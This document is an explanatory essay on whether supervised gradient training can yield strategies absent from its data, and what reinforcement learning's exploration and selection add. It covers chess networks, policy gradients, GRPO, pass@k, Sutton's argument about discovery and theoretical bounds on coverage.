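# Whether gradient-based training can produce new behaviour, and what exploration and selection add

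## How the two kinds of training work, and what counts as new

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function does something useful. Supervised training makes the network give higher probability to the outputs in a set of examples, such as sentences people have written or game moves they have played. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system makes attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Both kinds of training usually adjust the parameters by gradient descent. Researchers disagree about whether supervised training can produce strategies that appear in none of its examples, and whether RL creates strategies or only makes existing ones more frequent.

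If one chess network has learned only to predict what human players do, and another has learned only to win, which of them could play a good move that nobody has ever played? Close relatives of both networks exist, and they now share a design. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network named Maia-3 on blitz games from the website Lichess to predict the next move of a player with a given rating. It predicts the move the player made in 57.1% of test positions. The same team put its design into Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns from self-play, meaning games against copies or earlier versions of itself. Leela gained more than 100 Elo rating points, and configurations of it beat Stockfish, the perennial favourite, in major computer tournaments.

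The contrast between Maia-3 and Leela is less clear than it looks. Maia-3 gives some probability to every legal move, including moves no human has tried. It also can't simply look up its answers, because the test leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which a network could easily memorise, and most later positions are rare or unique. Leela's network learns by supervised training too, so the two systems don't differ in how their parameters change. Leela's training examples are positions from self-play games, and the targets are the moves that the engine's search favoured there.

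### The same step with different targets

Gradient descent is a method for reducing a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The algorithm moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes new data, and repeats.

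The networks compute a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in a given situation. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ produces output $y$ in situation $x$. The output is a move for a chess network and a whole answer for a language model. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that make up the text. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from a policy.

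Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, write the supervised update and the basic reinforcement learning update in one notation. Slightly simplified, and with $\eta$ for the size of the step, they are:

$$\text{Supervised:}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{*} \mid x), \qquad y^{*}\ \text{from the examples}$$

$$\text{Policy gradient:}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\; r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

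The supervised update raises the log-probability of the output in the example. This is the same as lowering a loss equal to the negative log-probability, which is why the update has a plus sign. The policy-gradient update raises the log-probability of a rollout in proportion to $r$, the reward it earned. The gradient term is identical in both lines, but $y$ comes from a different source in each, and only the policy gradient needs a score for it.

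Suppose a game position offers three moves, and the policy plays A with probability 0.70, B with 0.29 and C with 0.01. Only C wins. For simplicity, suppose also that the parameters are the three scores that the softmax function converts into these probabilities. A supervised update raises the target move's score by $\eta$ times one minus its probability, so an example that shows C raises C's score by $0.99\eta$. Under reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, about 99 rollouts in 100 play A or B and change nothing. The other plays C and raises its score by the same $0.99\eta$. The average increase in C's score per rollout is therefore a hundred times smaller than the increase from one supervised example.

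But the supervised example had to come from somebody who already played C. If the examples came from players who only chose A and B, each example would push C's score slightly lower. Policy-gradient training can teach C without a demonstration, as long as the policy samples C at least once.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the supervised gradient as a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for an exact match with the example and 0 for everything else, multiplied by a weight of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. For move C that weight is $1/0.01 = 100$, which is exactly the factor of a hundred. They consider the weight a defect because it causes huge, unstable updates on outputs to which the model assigns low probability, and they cancel it by multiplying the loss by the output's probability. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average score of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,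 rose from 15.9 to 31.6 with the correction and only to 18.0 without it, which is good evidence that the weight can do harm. But the weight also lets an example teach an output that the model would almost never have sampled, and with the correction the push towards C falls back to the policy gradient's level.

Barto and Dietterich's *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* illustrates learning from scores alone with the example of someone walking about with a mobile phone, looking for reception. Each reading of the signal strength shows how good the present spot is, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk. The only way to find out is exploration, which means trying actions whose value is still unknown. Selection then keeps or strengthens the variants that score highly and drops the rest. Exploration competes with exploitation, the use of what has worked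 so far, because a rollout used to try an untested move can't be used for the best known move. Supervised training on a fixed set of examples doesn't have this conflict.

Exploration need not be random. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, requires only that the outcome of a trial not be fully known beforehand, and allows any method of choosing what to try, however sophisticated. A policy trained on millions of human games can therefore still explore, and will probably explore better than one that moves at random.

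### How language models combine them

Language models go through both kinds of training in turn. They start with supervised training, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The model before reinforcement learning is called the base model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the model's answer is right, for instance by comparing it with the known solution of a mathematics problem or by running unit tests on code. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which scores only the final result, whereas a process reward scores each intermediate step.

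GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RLVR algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and one succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct attempt gets a weight of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem's rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, which makes a group with no successes less likely but still possible.

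*DeepSeekMath* also gives one gradient formula that covers GRPO, supervised training and several methods between them. The methods differ in where the outputs come from and how much weight each output gets.

| Method | Source of the outputs | Weight on each output |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on human examples | People | 1 |
| Distillation | Another, usually stronger, model | 1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | The model's own attempts | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
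| Basic policy gradient with a checker | The model's current attempts | The reward, 1 or 0 |
| GRPO | The model's recent attempts, in groups | Reward relative to the group |

Distillation is supervised training of one model on the outputs of another. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) treats such training as a policy gradient in which the teacher supplies the rollouts and every rollout counts equally. Rejection fine-tuning is supervised training on the model's own attempts that a checker judged correct. If the attempts come fresh from the current model at every step, rejection fine-tuning makes the same update as the basic policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0. Anyone who asks whether supervised training can discover anything therefore has to say whether the examples may include the model's own filtered attempts, because producing those examples already involved exploration and selection.

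### New to the data, to the model, to people

"New", like "supervised", has more than one meaning. A behaviour is new to the data if it is absent from the training examples, new to the model if the earlier model could not in practice have produced it, and new to people if no human knew of it before.

A behaviour can be new in one of these senses but not in another. Leela's network learns from self-play games, so its training examples may include a winning move that no human has ever played, which is new to people but not to the data. In distillation, a small model that learns a standard proof technique from a larger one may gain an ability well beyond what it could do before, even though the technique was in its training examples and has been in textbooks for a century.

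Calling a behaviour new to the training data also means little unless one specifies what the data must lack. Almost every long paragraph that a language model writes is absent, word for word, from its training texts, and it is unremarkable for a chess network to play an ordinary fork in a position it has never seen. The dispute is about new strategies, which are much harder to search for in a training set than exact text, especially when nobody outside the developer can inspect the set.

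The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew part of this distinction long before language models. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to whoever produced it, and H-creative (for "historical") if it has also never occurred to anyone before. Programs that rediscovered centuries-old scientific generalisations were only P-creative. These terms correspond roughly to "new to the model" and "new to people". She has no term for "new to the data", understandably, since nobody has a full record of the examples a person has learned from.

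Boden also sorts new ideas by how they arise, and several benchmarks for language models borrow this part of her scheme. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity stays within an accepted set of rules, a "conceptual space", and finds ideas that those rules allow but no one had thought of. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) puts move 37, a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo, in this category. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Chemists had taken organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, and Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop that constraint to propose that benzene was a ring. Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, because even a trivial rule change makes something newly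 possible.

Benchmarks tend to use narrower versions of these categories. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has matched training and test sets of mathematics problems for each type. The exploratory items test a larger version of a familiar task. For example, the model trains on counting rectangles inside an octagon and then has to count them inside a dodecagon. In a compositional item, the model practises finding roots of polynomials and greatest common divisors of whole numbers, then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. In a transformative item, the model practises counting the words it can spell from a handful of letters by working through the cases. The test then asks for the number of words of length $n$ from three letters, each available $n-1$ times. Working through cases fails for general $n$. The quick way is to count all $3^n$ strings and subtract the three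 that repeat a single letter throughout. This is a real change of method, but any combinatorics course teaches it, so a success would be new to the fine-tuning data and perhaps to the model, but not to people.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) bases its tasks on the combinational and exploratory types and leaves out transformation. *CreativeBench* (2026) also tests combination and exploration, and reports that larger scale helped with combination but did little for exploration. Boden had thought combination was the hardest type for computers because programs lacked an adult's rich store of associations. Training on most of what people have written may well have supplied those associations.

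### Why "never" needs a number

Boden defines transformational ideas as those that could not have arisen before the rules changed. No text from a language model can literally meet that standard, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite answer that the model's format permits has some probability, however small, both before and after training. Claims about what a model can or cannot do must therefore include a number of attempts.

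The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it on Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with a hundred. Drawing exactly $k$ attempts per problem gives a noisy figure, so they drew $n = 200$, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed for each problem

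$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over the problems. The denominator counts the ways of picking $k$ attempts out of $n$, and the numerator counts the ways of picking only failures. The fraction is thus the chance that a random handful of $k$ contains no success.

If two of ten attempts are correct and $k = 3$, there are 120 ways to pick three attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is $1 - 56/120 \approx 0.53$. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler method of putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. Here the observed rate is 0.2, and the simpler method gives 0.49. The bias arises because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ bends downwards, so underestimating $p$ lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

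The measure has weaknesses that matter in later disputes. Success at large $k$ depends on the sampling settings. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature, a setting that controls how varied the outputs are, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. In mathematics, a model can also reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts, so Yue and colleagues checked a selection of the solutions by hand. This is less of a problem for code, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

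Codex had a 0.005 probability of solving one of Chen and colleagues' example problems on each attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 39% in a hundred attempts and more than 99% in a thousand, so whether Codex "could" solve the problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by defining a question as accessible only if the chance of a correct answer exceeds a stated threshold. Chances far below $1/n$ will rarely show up in $n$ samples. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about $3/n$, which means the rate could still be 0.3% after 1,024 failures.

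An answer's probability is exactly zero only when the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, as many do at each step. Chen and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Some answers are then impossible, but only because of that sampler setting. Unlimited sampling is no better as a standard for what counts as new because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution if the number of samples, $k$, were astronomically large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, uniform sampling would produce a particular 100-token answer about once in $10^{500}$ tries.

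Coverage expresses the same idea as a waiting time, the expected number of samples needed to get a correct response. When the success probability is 0.005, the wait is 200 samples. If training cuts that to two, most researchers would call it sharpening, which means making outputs the model could already produce more frequent without adding others. If the wait falls from a trillion samples to two, it is fair to call the answer new to the model, because it was out of practical reach before training, even though its probability was never zero. For starting waits between 200 and a trillion, the verdict depends on how many samples one counts as within practical reach. The waiting time also affects training, because a policy gradient with only an outcome reward has nothing to reinforce on a problem until one of the model's own rollouts succeeds.

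## The argument that discovery needs variation, evaluation and retention

Policy-gradient training needs a score for every rollout, while supervised training needs only examples. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, thinks a difference of this kind decides which systems can discover anything. He made the case in June 2026 in a speech called "AI Creativity and Discovery". According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, his target was "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that learn from a mass of examples and don't evaluate their own output at runtime, while they are in use. The argument has five premises:

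1. A generative model trained on examples produces outputs that resemble them.
2. When an output is good, this is usually because the source material was good.
3. The model chooses its outputs partly at random, so some of them go beyond the source material. These are the novel ones.
4. The model can't tell which of its novel outputs are good.
5. Discovery takes three steps: variation (generating different options), evaluation (testing them) and selective retention (keeping the ones that work).

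A system that only generates completes the first of the three steps, so by the fifth premise it doesn't discover anything.

Sutton also makes a stronger claim, that the outputs of generative models are good when they follow the data and novel when they follow chance, but never both at once. But a model that can't recognise a good idea may still produce one. Sutton himself describes novelty that "flickers away and is lost" because its value goes unrecognised, which implies that some of it has value. Given a hundred attempts instead of one, Codex wrote correct programs for more programming problems, and unit tests identified which programs were correct.

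The evaluation can come from outside the model. A user may pick the best of several generated images, or a task may have a clear test, such as checkmate, a formally valid proof or a program that runs. Sutton therefore accepts that some systems built on generative models have gone beyond imitation. His examples of "true creativity and true discovery" include AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which play games; AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes; AlphaProof, which proves theorems; GT Sophy, a racing program; and Claude Code, a programming agent built on a language model.

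He describes the variation in discovery as partly blind. A chess player who considers three sensible moves isn't choosing at random, but still has to find out which is best. This fits Barto's definition of exploration, which allows informed guesses.

### Campbell, Dennett and Cziko

Sutton's three steps closely match a theory that the psychologist Donald Campbell published in 1960 under the name "blind variation and selective retention". The slides *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015) find the idea in an 1855 book by Alexander Bain, published four years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Campbell argued, in a passage Cziko (1995) quotes in *Universal Selection Theory*, that to gain new knowledge one has to go beyond what one already knows. Existing knowledge gives no guidance in doing so, so the first moves are "fumbling in the dark", and one can identify the ones that worked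 only in hindsight.

In a 1975 essay, "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", the philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the same pattern to every kind of adaptive improvement. The law of effect is the psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle that animals repeat what succeeds and abandon what fails. Dennett later arranged the ways of generating and testing in a tower (described in Godfrey-Smith, 2018, *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*). Darwinian creatures adapt only by natural selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can run the trials in their heads and discard bad options before acting. Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to learn what others have discovered.

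Godfrey-Smith thinks the tower needs another level for Humean creatures, which learn by classical conditioning, as Pavlov's dogs did when they learned that a bell came before food. These animals learn that two events are correlated without trying anything out. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, can learn this way, and the surveys he relies on don't report trial-and-error learning in it. The boundary between the two kinds of learning is disputed because an experimenter can often describe the same learning either way. For example, an animal that repeats a rewarded action may have learned that the feeling of performing it predicts food.

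Classical conditioning is a difficulty for Dennett's claim that all improvement rests on generate-and-test, but a smaller one for Sutton. A dog that learns to predict food responds by salivating, which it could already do. Cziko likewise argues that conditioning lets an animal anticipate events but can't give it useful new behaviour. Sutton also counts prediction as a basic form of animal learning alongside trial and error.

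Cziko (1995) applied the theory to neural networks in *Evolutionary Computing*, another chapter of *Without Miracles*, 31 years before Sutton's speech. Backpropagation computes the gradient for each weight in a network, and a deterministic formula adjusts the weights. Cziko saw this as the first clear case in the book of adaptation without blind variation, and calls such learning "instructionist". For example, a network can learn to tell from sonar echoes whether an object on the seabed is a rock or a mine, but somebody must already know the right answer for every training echo. Cziko concludes that the procedure can't discover new knowledge and is only "a way of transferring knowledge from one source to another". Cziko contrasts it with the reinforcement learning that Barto, Sutton and their colleagues developed in the early 1980s, which learns by selection and taught one system to balance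 a pole on a moving cart.

Cziko found one role for blind variation in backpropagation. Training starts from random weights and can get stuck at a poor solution that no small step improves. The remedy is to restart from other random weights and keep the better result. Sutton also treats the initial weights as a source of variation, which acts mostly at the start of training. He adds that networks can lose their ability to learn as training continues. Continual backpropagation is meant to prevent this by repeatedly introducing new random units.

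### Outputs that follow from the data but aren't in it

The claim that an output is either good because of the data or novel because of chance leaves out generalisation. Cziko's own chapter contains the counterexample of a trained sonar network, which may correctly classify echoes it has never received before. Suppose it labels an echo from an unexplored stretch of seabed "mine", and a diver confirms it. The label follows from the training data, although the data don't include that echo paired with its label. It doesn't come from chance, because the trained network always gives the same output for the same echo. Nobody knew the answer before the dive, so the knowledge was also new to people.

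Giving a correct label is different from devising a strategy, and networks may generalise well on small questions and badly on large ones. But that would be a limit on how far they generalise, and it wouldn't follow from the premise that all good output is copied and all new output is random.

Sutton's best reply comes from a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. When Patel asked whether people had sculpted whatever generalisation these models show, Sutton agreed that researchers had, and added that "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well." Gradient descent finds some solution to the problems in the training set. If many solutions exist and only some carry over to new cases, he sees nothing in the algorithm that favours those. Patel pointed to language models that had progressed from sums to Olympiad mathematics. Sutton replied that nobody really knows what information those models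 had already received, and that finding a problem's only solution isn't generalisation. Where networks do generalise well, he credits researchers who tried one design after another until something worked.

The reply has some force, since researchers did select designs in this way, but it changes the claim. The speech was about models that can't evaluate their output at runtime, and the researchers' trials ended long before runtime. If the researchers found a design that generalises well, the finished network can give good new answers without evaluating anything.

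Cziko suspects that scientists found backpropagation itself through repeated trials, and *The Principle of Blind Variation* follows Campbell in postulating that all informed guessing goes back to earlier blind variation and selection. These claims may well be true, but they can't distinguish supervised training from reinforcement learning, because people arrived at both by trial and error.

Sutton's other evidence is catastrophic interference, in which a network that trains on something new often loses what it had learned before. This is a serious fault in a system that has to keep learning, but it is much weaker evidence about how a network trained once on a broad mixture of examples will handle a new case. To test whether gradient descent tends to find solutions that generalise, researchers can train a network on data that both a general rule and a memorised list would fit.

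### Whether the training loss is an evaluation

Supervised training does involve evaluation, since the loss scores the network's predictions at every step. Patel made this point to Sutton in the interview. He described next-token prediction as a guess followed by an update based on how surprising the actual token was, and compared it to reinforcement learning over a very short horizon.

Sutton replied that the next token in a text is what the model *should say*, not the world's response to something the model did. He and Barto make the same distinction in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM), where Sutton contrasts evaluative feedback, which is a reward or a penalty, with instructive feedback, which gives the action the system should have taken.

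The loss measures agreement with the human's move, so it penalises a network for playing better than the human. In the earlier game position with three moves, the policy played A with probability 0.70, but only C won. If the human in the example played A, the policy's loss is $-\ln 0.70 \approx 0.36$. A network that plays C with probability 0.99 and A with probability 0.007 has a loss of $-\ln 0.007 \approx 4.96$ on the same example. That is nearly fourteen times as high, and the next update will push the network back towards the losing move.

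Sutton is right that imitation loss can't identify a better move, but it can still select a better method of prediction. The examples contain the moves people played but not a method for predicting them, so training has to find an internal procedure that does this. A network that predicts chess moves may develop a way of assessing threats because this lowers its loss, and the procedure could then produce good moves in positions unlike any in the data. Cziko's phrase about transferring knowledge doesn't cover this case, since nobody had the procedure in a form that could be transferred.

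The objection is also stronger when the examples record facts about the world. In the interview, Sutton complains that language models have no "ground truth", because nothing in their training defines the right thing to say. But a prediction about what will happen can be compared with what does happen. Sutton's own design for an intelligent agent includes a model of the world that learns from these comparisons, and he says it learns mostly from sensation and only a little from reward. A network trained on recorded outcomes, such as who won each game, also receives a correct answer at each step. Yet it learns to evaluate positions, and another system can use those evaluations to choose moves that nobody has played.

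### AlphaFold and models trained with a checker

AlphaFold therefore fits poorly on Sutton's list. Its developers trained it mainly by supervised learning, on protein structures that laboratories had already determined. It makes no moves and receives no reward. Its correct predictions of structures that nobody had determined are new to people, although by Cziko's account it should only transfer what the laboratories knew.

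Sutton could reply that AlphaFold doesn't imitate anybody, because the protein structures it trained on came from nature, and that an experiment can show whether a prediction is right. He could add that AlphaFold does evaluate its output at runtime, since it gives an estimate of its own accuracy with each structure. This is probably his best defence, but AlphaFold learned to estimate its accuracy through supervised training too. If such training can supply both the proposals and a useful judgement of them, then a model can meet Sutton's conditions without reinforcement learning, provided its training examples contain information about which answers are correct.

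Language models trained with RLVR meet the conditions more plainly. The rollouts supply the variation, a program evaluates them by checking their answers, and the parameter update retains what worked. Several readers of the speech objected that Sutton's description fitted an earlier generation of language models and overlooked this training. He would answer that he had limited his claim to ordinary generative AI and counted Claude Code among the discoverers. He had already said in the interview with Communications of the ACM that language models use the tools of reinforcement learning, both in learning from human feedback and in the runtime processes "mistakenly called 'reasoning'".

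This answer leaves it unclear when the evaluation has to happen. During RLVR a model may find and keep a method it had never used, then after training apply it to a new problem in a single attempt, with no checker running. By the runtime criterion it is then an ordinary generative model, even though it is using something it discovered. A model without a checker may also write out a solution, notice an error and start again. Patel offered such self-correction as evidence that language models can adapt within a conversation. Sutton replied that they don't adjust when something unexpected happens, which is true of their parameters but not of the text they write next. If a model's revised answers are right more often than its first ones, it has evaluated its own output to some degree.

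Creative thinking doesn't divide neatly into variation, evaluation and retention. Gabora (2013) rejects Campbell's theory as an account of creativity partly because each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the standards by which he judged the next. Her objection is a good one for painting and open-ended research, where people revise what they are looking for. It is weaker for the proofs and programs on which RLVR relies, because the checker applies the same test to every attempt. According to The Decoder, nobody yet knows how far Sutton's approach extends beyond games, programming and other clearly testable tasks.

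Sutton's 2025 position was more critical of language models than the speech. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a "prior", a stock of reasonable approaches that lets it succeed some of the time, and that experience can then improve the model. Sutton rejected the word because, he said, a prior is an initial belief about the truth, and a system with no goal has no truth to hold beliefs about. He also expected systems that learn from experience alone to outperform systems built on human knowledge, as he thinks they always have in AI.

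Pretraining on text can shorten the search because it makes the first successes far more likely. Most of the knowledge in the text came from other people's trial and error, so the model benefits from their experience, as Dennett's Gregorian creatures do. Patel gave the example of Arctic seal hunting, which is too complicated for anyone to work out alone and which each generation learns by copying its elders. Sutton agreed with this account but called such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He may be right about animals in general, but a language model starts with the copying, and experiments will have to show how much trial and error can then add.

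### Definition and prediction

Part of the argument is true by definition. If discovery includes recognising the value of what one has found, then a system that can't recognise value can't make discoveries, and no experiment could show otherwise. Suppose a model prints a correct proof of an open conjecture, and a mathematician first reads and checks it a year later. On Sutton's definition, the discovery happened when the mathematician recognised the proof. We can use this definition to decide who gets credit for the discovery, but not to explain how the model produced the proof or predict what it will produce.

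Cziko saw the same problem in Campbell. The statement that new knowledge "of necessity" requires fumbling in the dark may be true by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried. But Campbell's claim that blind variation and selective retention is fundamental to every real increase in knowledge could be false, because one can describe worlds in which knowledge grows by passively absorbing associations. Cziko concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every mechanism producing a good fit works by selection. For example, a locksmith can press a blank key into a lock and file it along the marks, making a key that fits without trying and rejecting other keys. Cziko still holds that "emergent" knowledge, which is new in a strong sense, needs selection. This claim also risks becoming true by definition if "emergent" comes to mean whatever copying can't explain.

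Simonton's *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* offers a way to keep such claims testable. It describes an idea by its initial probability, its eventual usefulness, and how much its creator knew about that usefulness beforehand. Researchers can measure the first two for a language model by sampling it to estimate how often it produces an answer and using a checker to determine whether that answer is right. The third is harder to measure, but the model's ability to rank its own answers before they are checked is a reasonable substitute.

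Stated in these terms, the argument yields several predictions that could turn out to be false. Sutton didn't put them in this form and might not accept all of them.

| Prediction | Kind of novelty | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only to imitate doesn't produce good strategies that its examples lack | New to the data | It uses such a strategy reliably, without a checker |
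| Gradient descent has no preference for solutions that generalise | New to the data | Networks regularly learn a general rule when a memorised list would fit equally well |
| Adding evaluation and retention to a generative model lets it discover | New to the model | Training with a checker only makes its existing solutions more frequent |
| Reinforcement learning stops finding new strategies when it loses exploration or selection | New to the model | It finds them equally well without one of the two |
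| Discoveries come from systems that can test their results | New to people | Untested single outputs yield discoveries at a similar rate |

The word "reliably" is necessary in the first row because even a random sampler occasionally gets something right. Sutton and the critics of RLVR differ most sharply on the third prediction. Sutton treats evaluation as the main thing generative models lack. Some critics reply that RLVR supplies evaluation and retention but too little variation, because the model samples only outputs it was already fairly likely to produce.

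The first prediction is hard to test on commercial language models. As Sutton told Patel, outsiders can't tell what information such a model has already received, so a surprising answer may be a remembered one. A fair test needs either a model whose training examples the experimenters can search or a task they have designed so that those examples can't contain the strategy.

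## Mathematical results on what reward-driven training can reach

Critics who say that RLVR supplies too little variation are partly pointing out that the rarer a success is, the longer training must run before there is one to reinforce. Several groups of theorists have worked out how this affects the resources needed to train from a given base model. Their theorems concern behaviour that is new to the model, and do not address whether it appeared in the training data or was already known to people.

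### A batch in which everything fails

With a 0/1 outcome reward, a training step in which every rollout fails does not change the parameters, because both the basic policy gradient and GRPO give every rollout a weight of zero.

If a step makes 768 attempts (48 prompts with 16 rollouts each) and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in the step is $1-(1-p)^{768}$.

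| Success chance per attempt | Chance of a success in one step | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.96% | 1 step |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.4% | 14 steps |
| 1 in a million | 0.08% | 1,300 steps |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00008% | 1.3 million steps |

Training can get started with a success rate of one in 10,000. When a success occurs, GRPO gives it a weight of about +3.87 and each of the 15 failures in its group about −0.26. If the update makes similar successes more likely, the next one comes sooner. But if the success rate is one in a billion, a 300-step run has only about one chance in 4,300 of containing any success.

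Penalizing wrong answers doesn't help much. If wrong answers earn −1 and right answers 0, GRPO still makes no update from a batch of failures, because it subtracts the mean reward. The basic policy gradient does change the parameters, making the sampled answers less likely. But if each answer has its own softmax score, penalizing one answer raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Common wrong answers therefore gain the most, and a right answer with a one-in-a-billion probability gains almost nothing.

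All this applies to the gradient estimated from one batch. The exact gradient, averaged over every batch the policy might produce, is very small when success is rare, but it isn't zero. Some of the theorems below assume exact gradients, so any failure they prove can't be due to unlucky sampling.

### What coverage measures

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define the coverage of a policy $\pi$ as

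$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^{\star}_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^{\star}_x$ is the set of best possible responses to prompt $x$. The fraction is the expected wait for one of those responses, and the formula averages it over the prompts, so a lower number means better coverage.

The measure averages waits across prompts, so it depends heavily on the hardest ones. If a model succeeds half the time on 99 prompts and once in a billion attempts on the hundredth, its accuracy is 49.5% but its average wait for a success is about ten million samples. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ enormously in coverage.

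Coverage also determines how well the base model can do without training. Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. It misses the best response at most a fraction $\mathcal{C}/N$ of the time. A trained model should match that quality in a single attempt, ideally without needing vastly more samples during training than best-of-$N$ uses.

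### Whether cleverer exploration can avoid the wait

A learner might do better by choosing its attempts deliberately. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) distinguish the number of responses this requires the model to generate from the number that must be scored. An earlier algorithm, XPO, gives the policy a bonus for trying informative responses. In a simple class of models, the number of scored responses it needs grows with the number of features and the accuracy required, however poor the base model's coverage is.

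Foster and colleagues prove that no such trick removes the need to generate many responses. They measure coverage by dividing each response's probability under the ideal policy by its probability under the base model, and taking the largest ratio. If the ideal policy gives a response half the time and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, the ratio for that response is 500,000. In the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must generate roughly as many responses as the largest ratio, up to a ceiling set by how far the training objective lets the policy depart from the base model.

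The proof assumes that only one of many possible responses is good and that the learner doesn't know which. The learner may sample from the base model or from any other setting of the parameters. It can try different settings until it finds one that favours the good response, but the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of features. It can also keep sampling from the base model until the good response appears. The only other option is to have at least an eighth of all possible responses scored, which is infeasible for all but very short texts.

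Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit. It generates many pairs of responses from the base model but requests scores only for pairs whose features differ enough from those it has already scored. The number of responses it generates still grows with the coverage ratio, but the number of scores it requests doesn't. This kind of exploration saves the most where evaluation is slow or expensive, as with human judges or laboratory experiments. It would save much less in RLVR on mathematics, where comparing a final answer with the known one takes almost no time or computation.

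### When the correct answer is out of reach

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count reward queries, the number of times the learner asks a checker to score something. In their model each prompt has exactly one correct response of $N$ tokens, and each token comes from a vocabulary of $k$. The model's score for a token is a weighted sum of fixed features, and some setting of the weights separates every correct token from the wrong ones by a margin $\gamma$. On prompts where the base model produces the correct response with probability at least $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of queries that, leaving out logarithmic factors, grows as

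$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^{2}}$$

For small $\alpha$ the first term dominates, so a base model that is ten times less likely to succeed needs about ten times as many queries. A model with no information about the answer picks tokens uniformly, so $\alpha = k^{-N}$ and the number of queries grows exponentially with the response length.

To reduce its error to 5% across a collection of prompts, a learner must handle all but the hardest 5%, so the amount of training it needs depends on the base model's success rate at that boundary. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove matching lower bounds, showing that for some problems no learner with a base model and an outcome reward can do appreciably better. They also show that better supervised training can't generally remove this barrier. In the worst case, if a supervised learner has too few examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$,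 the model it produces does no better than uniform guessing on the prompts at that boundary.

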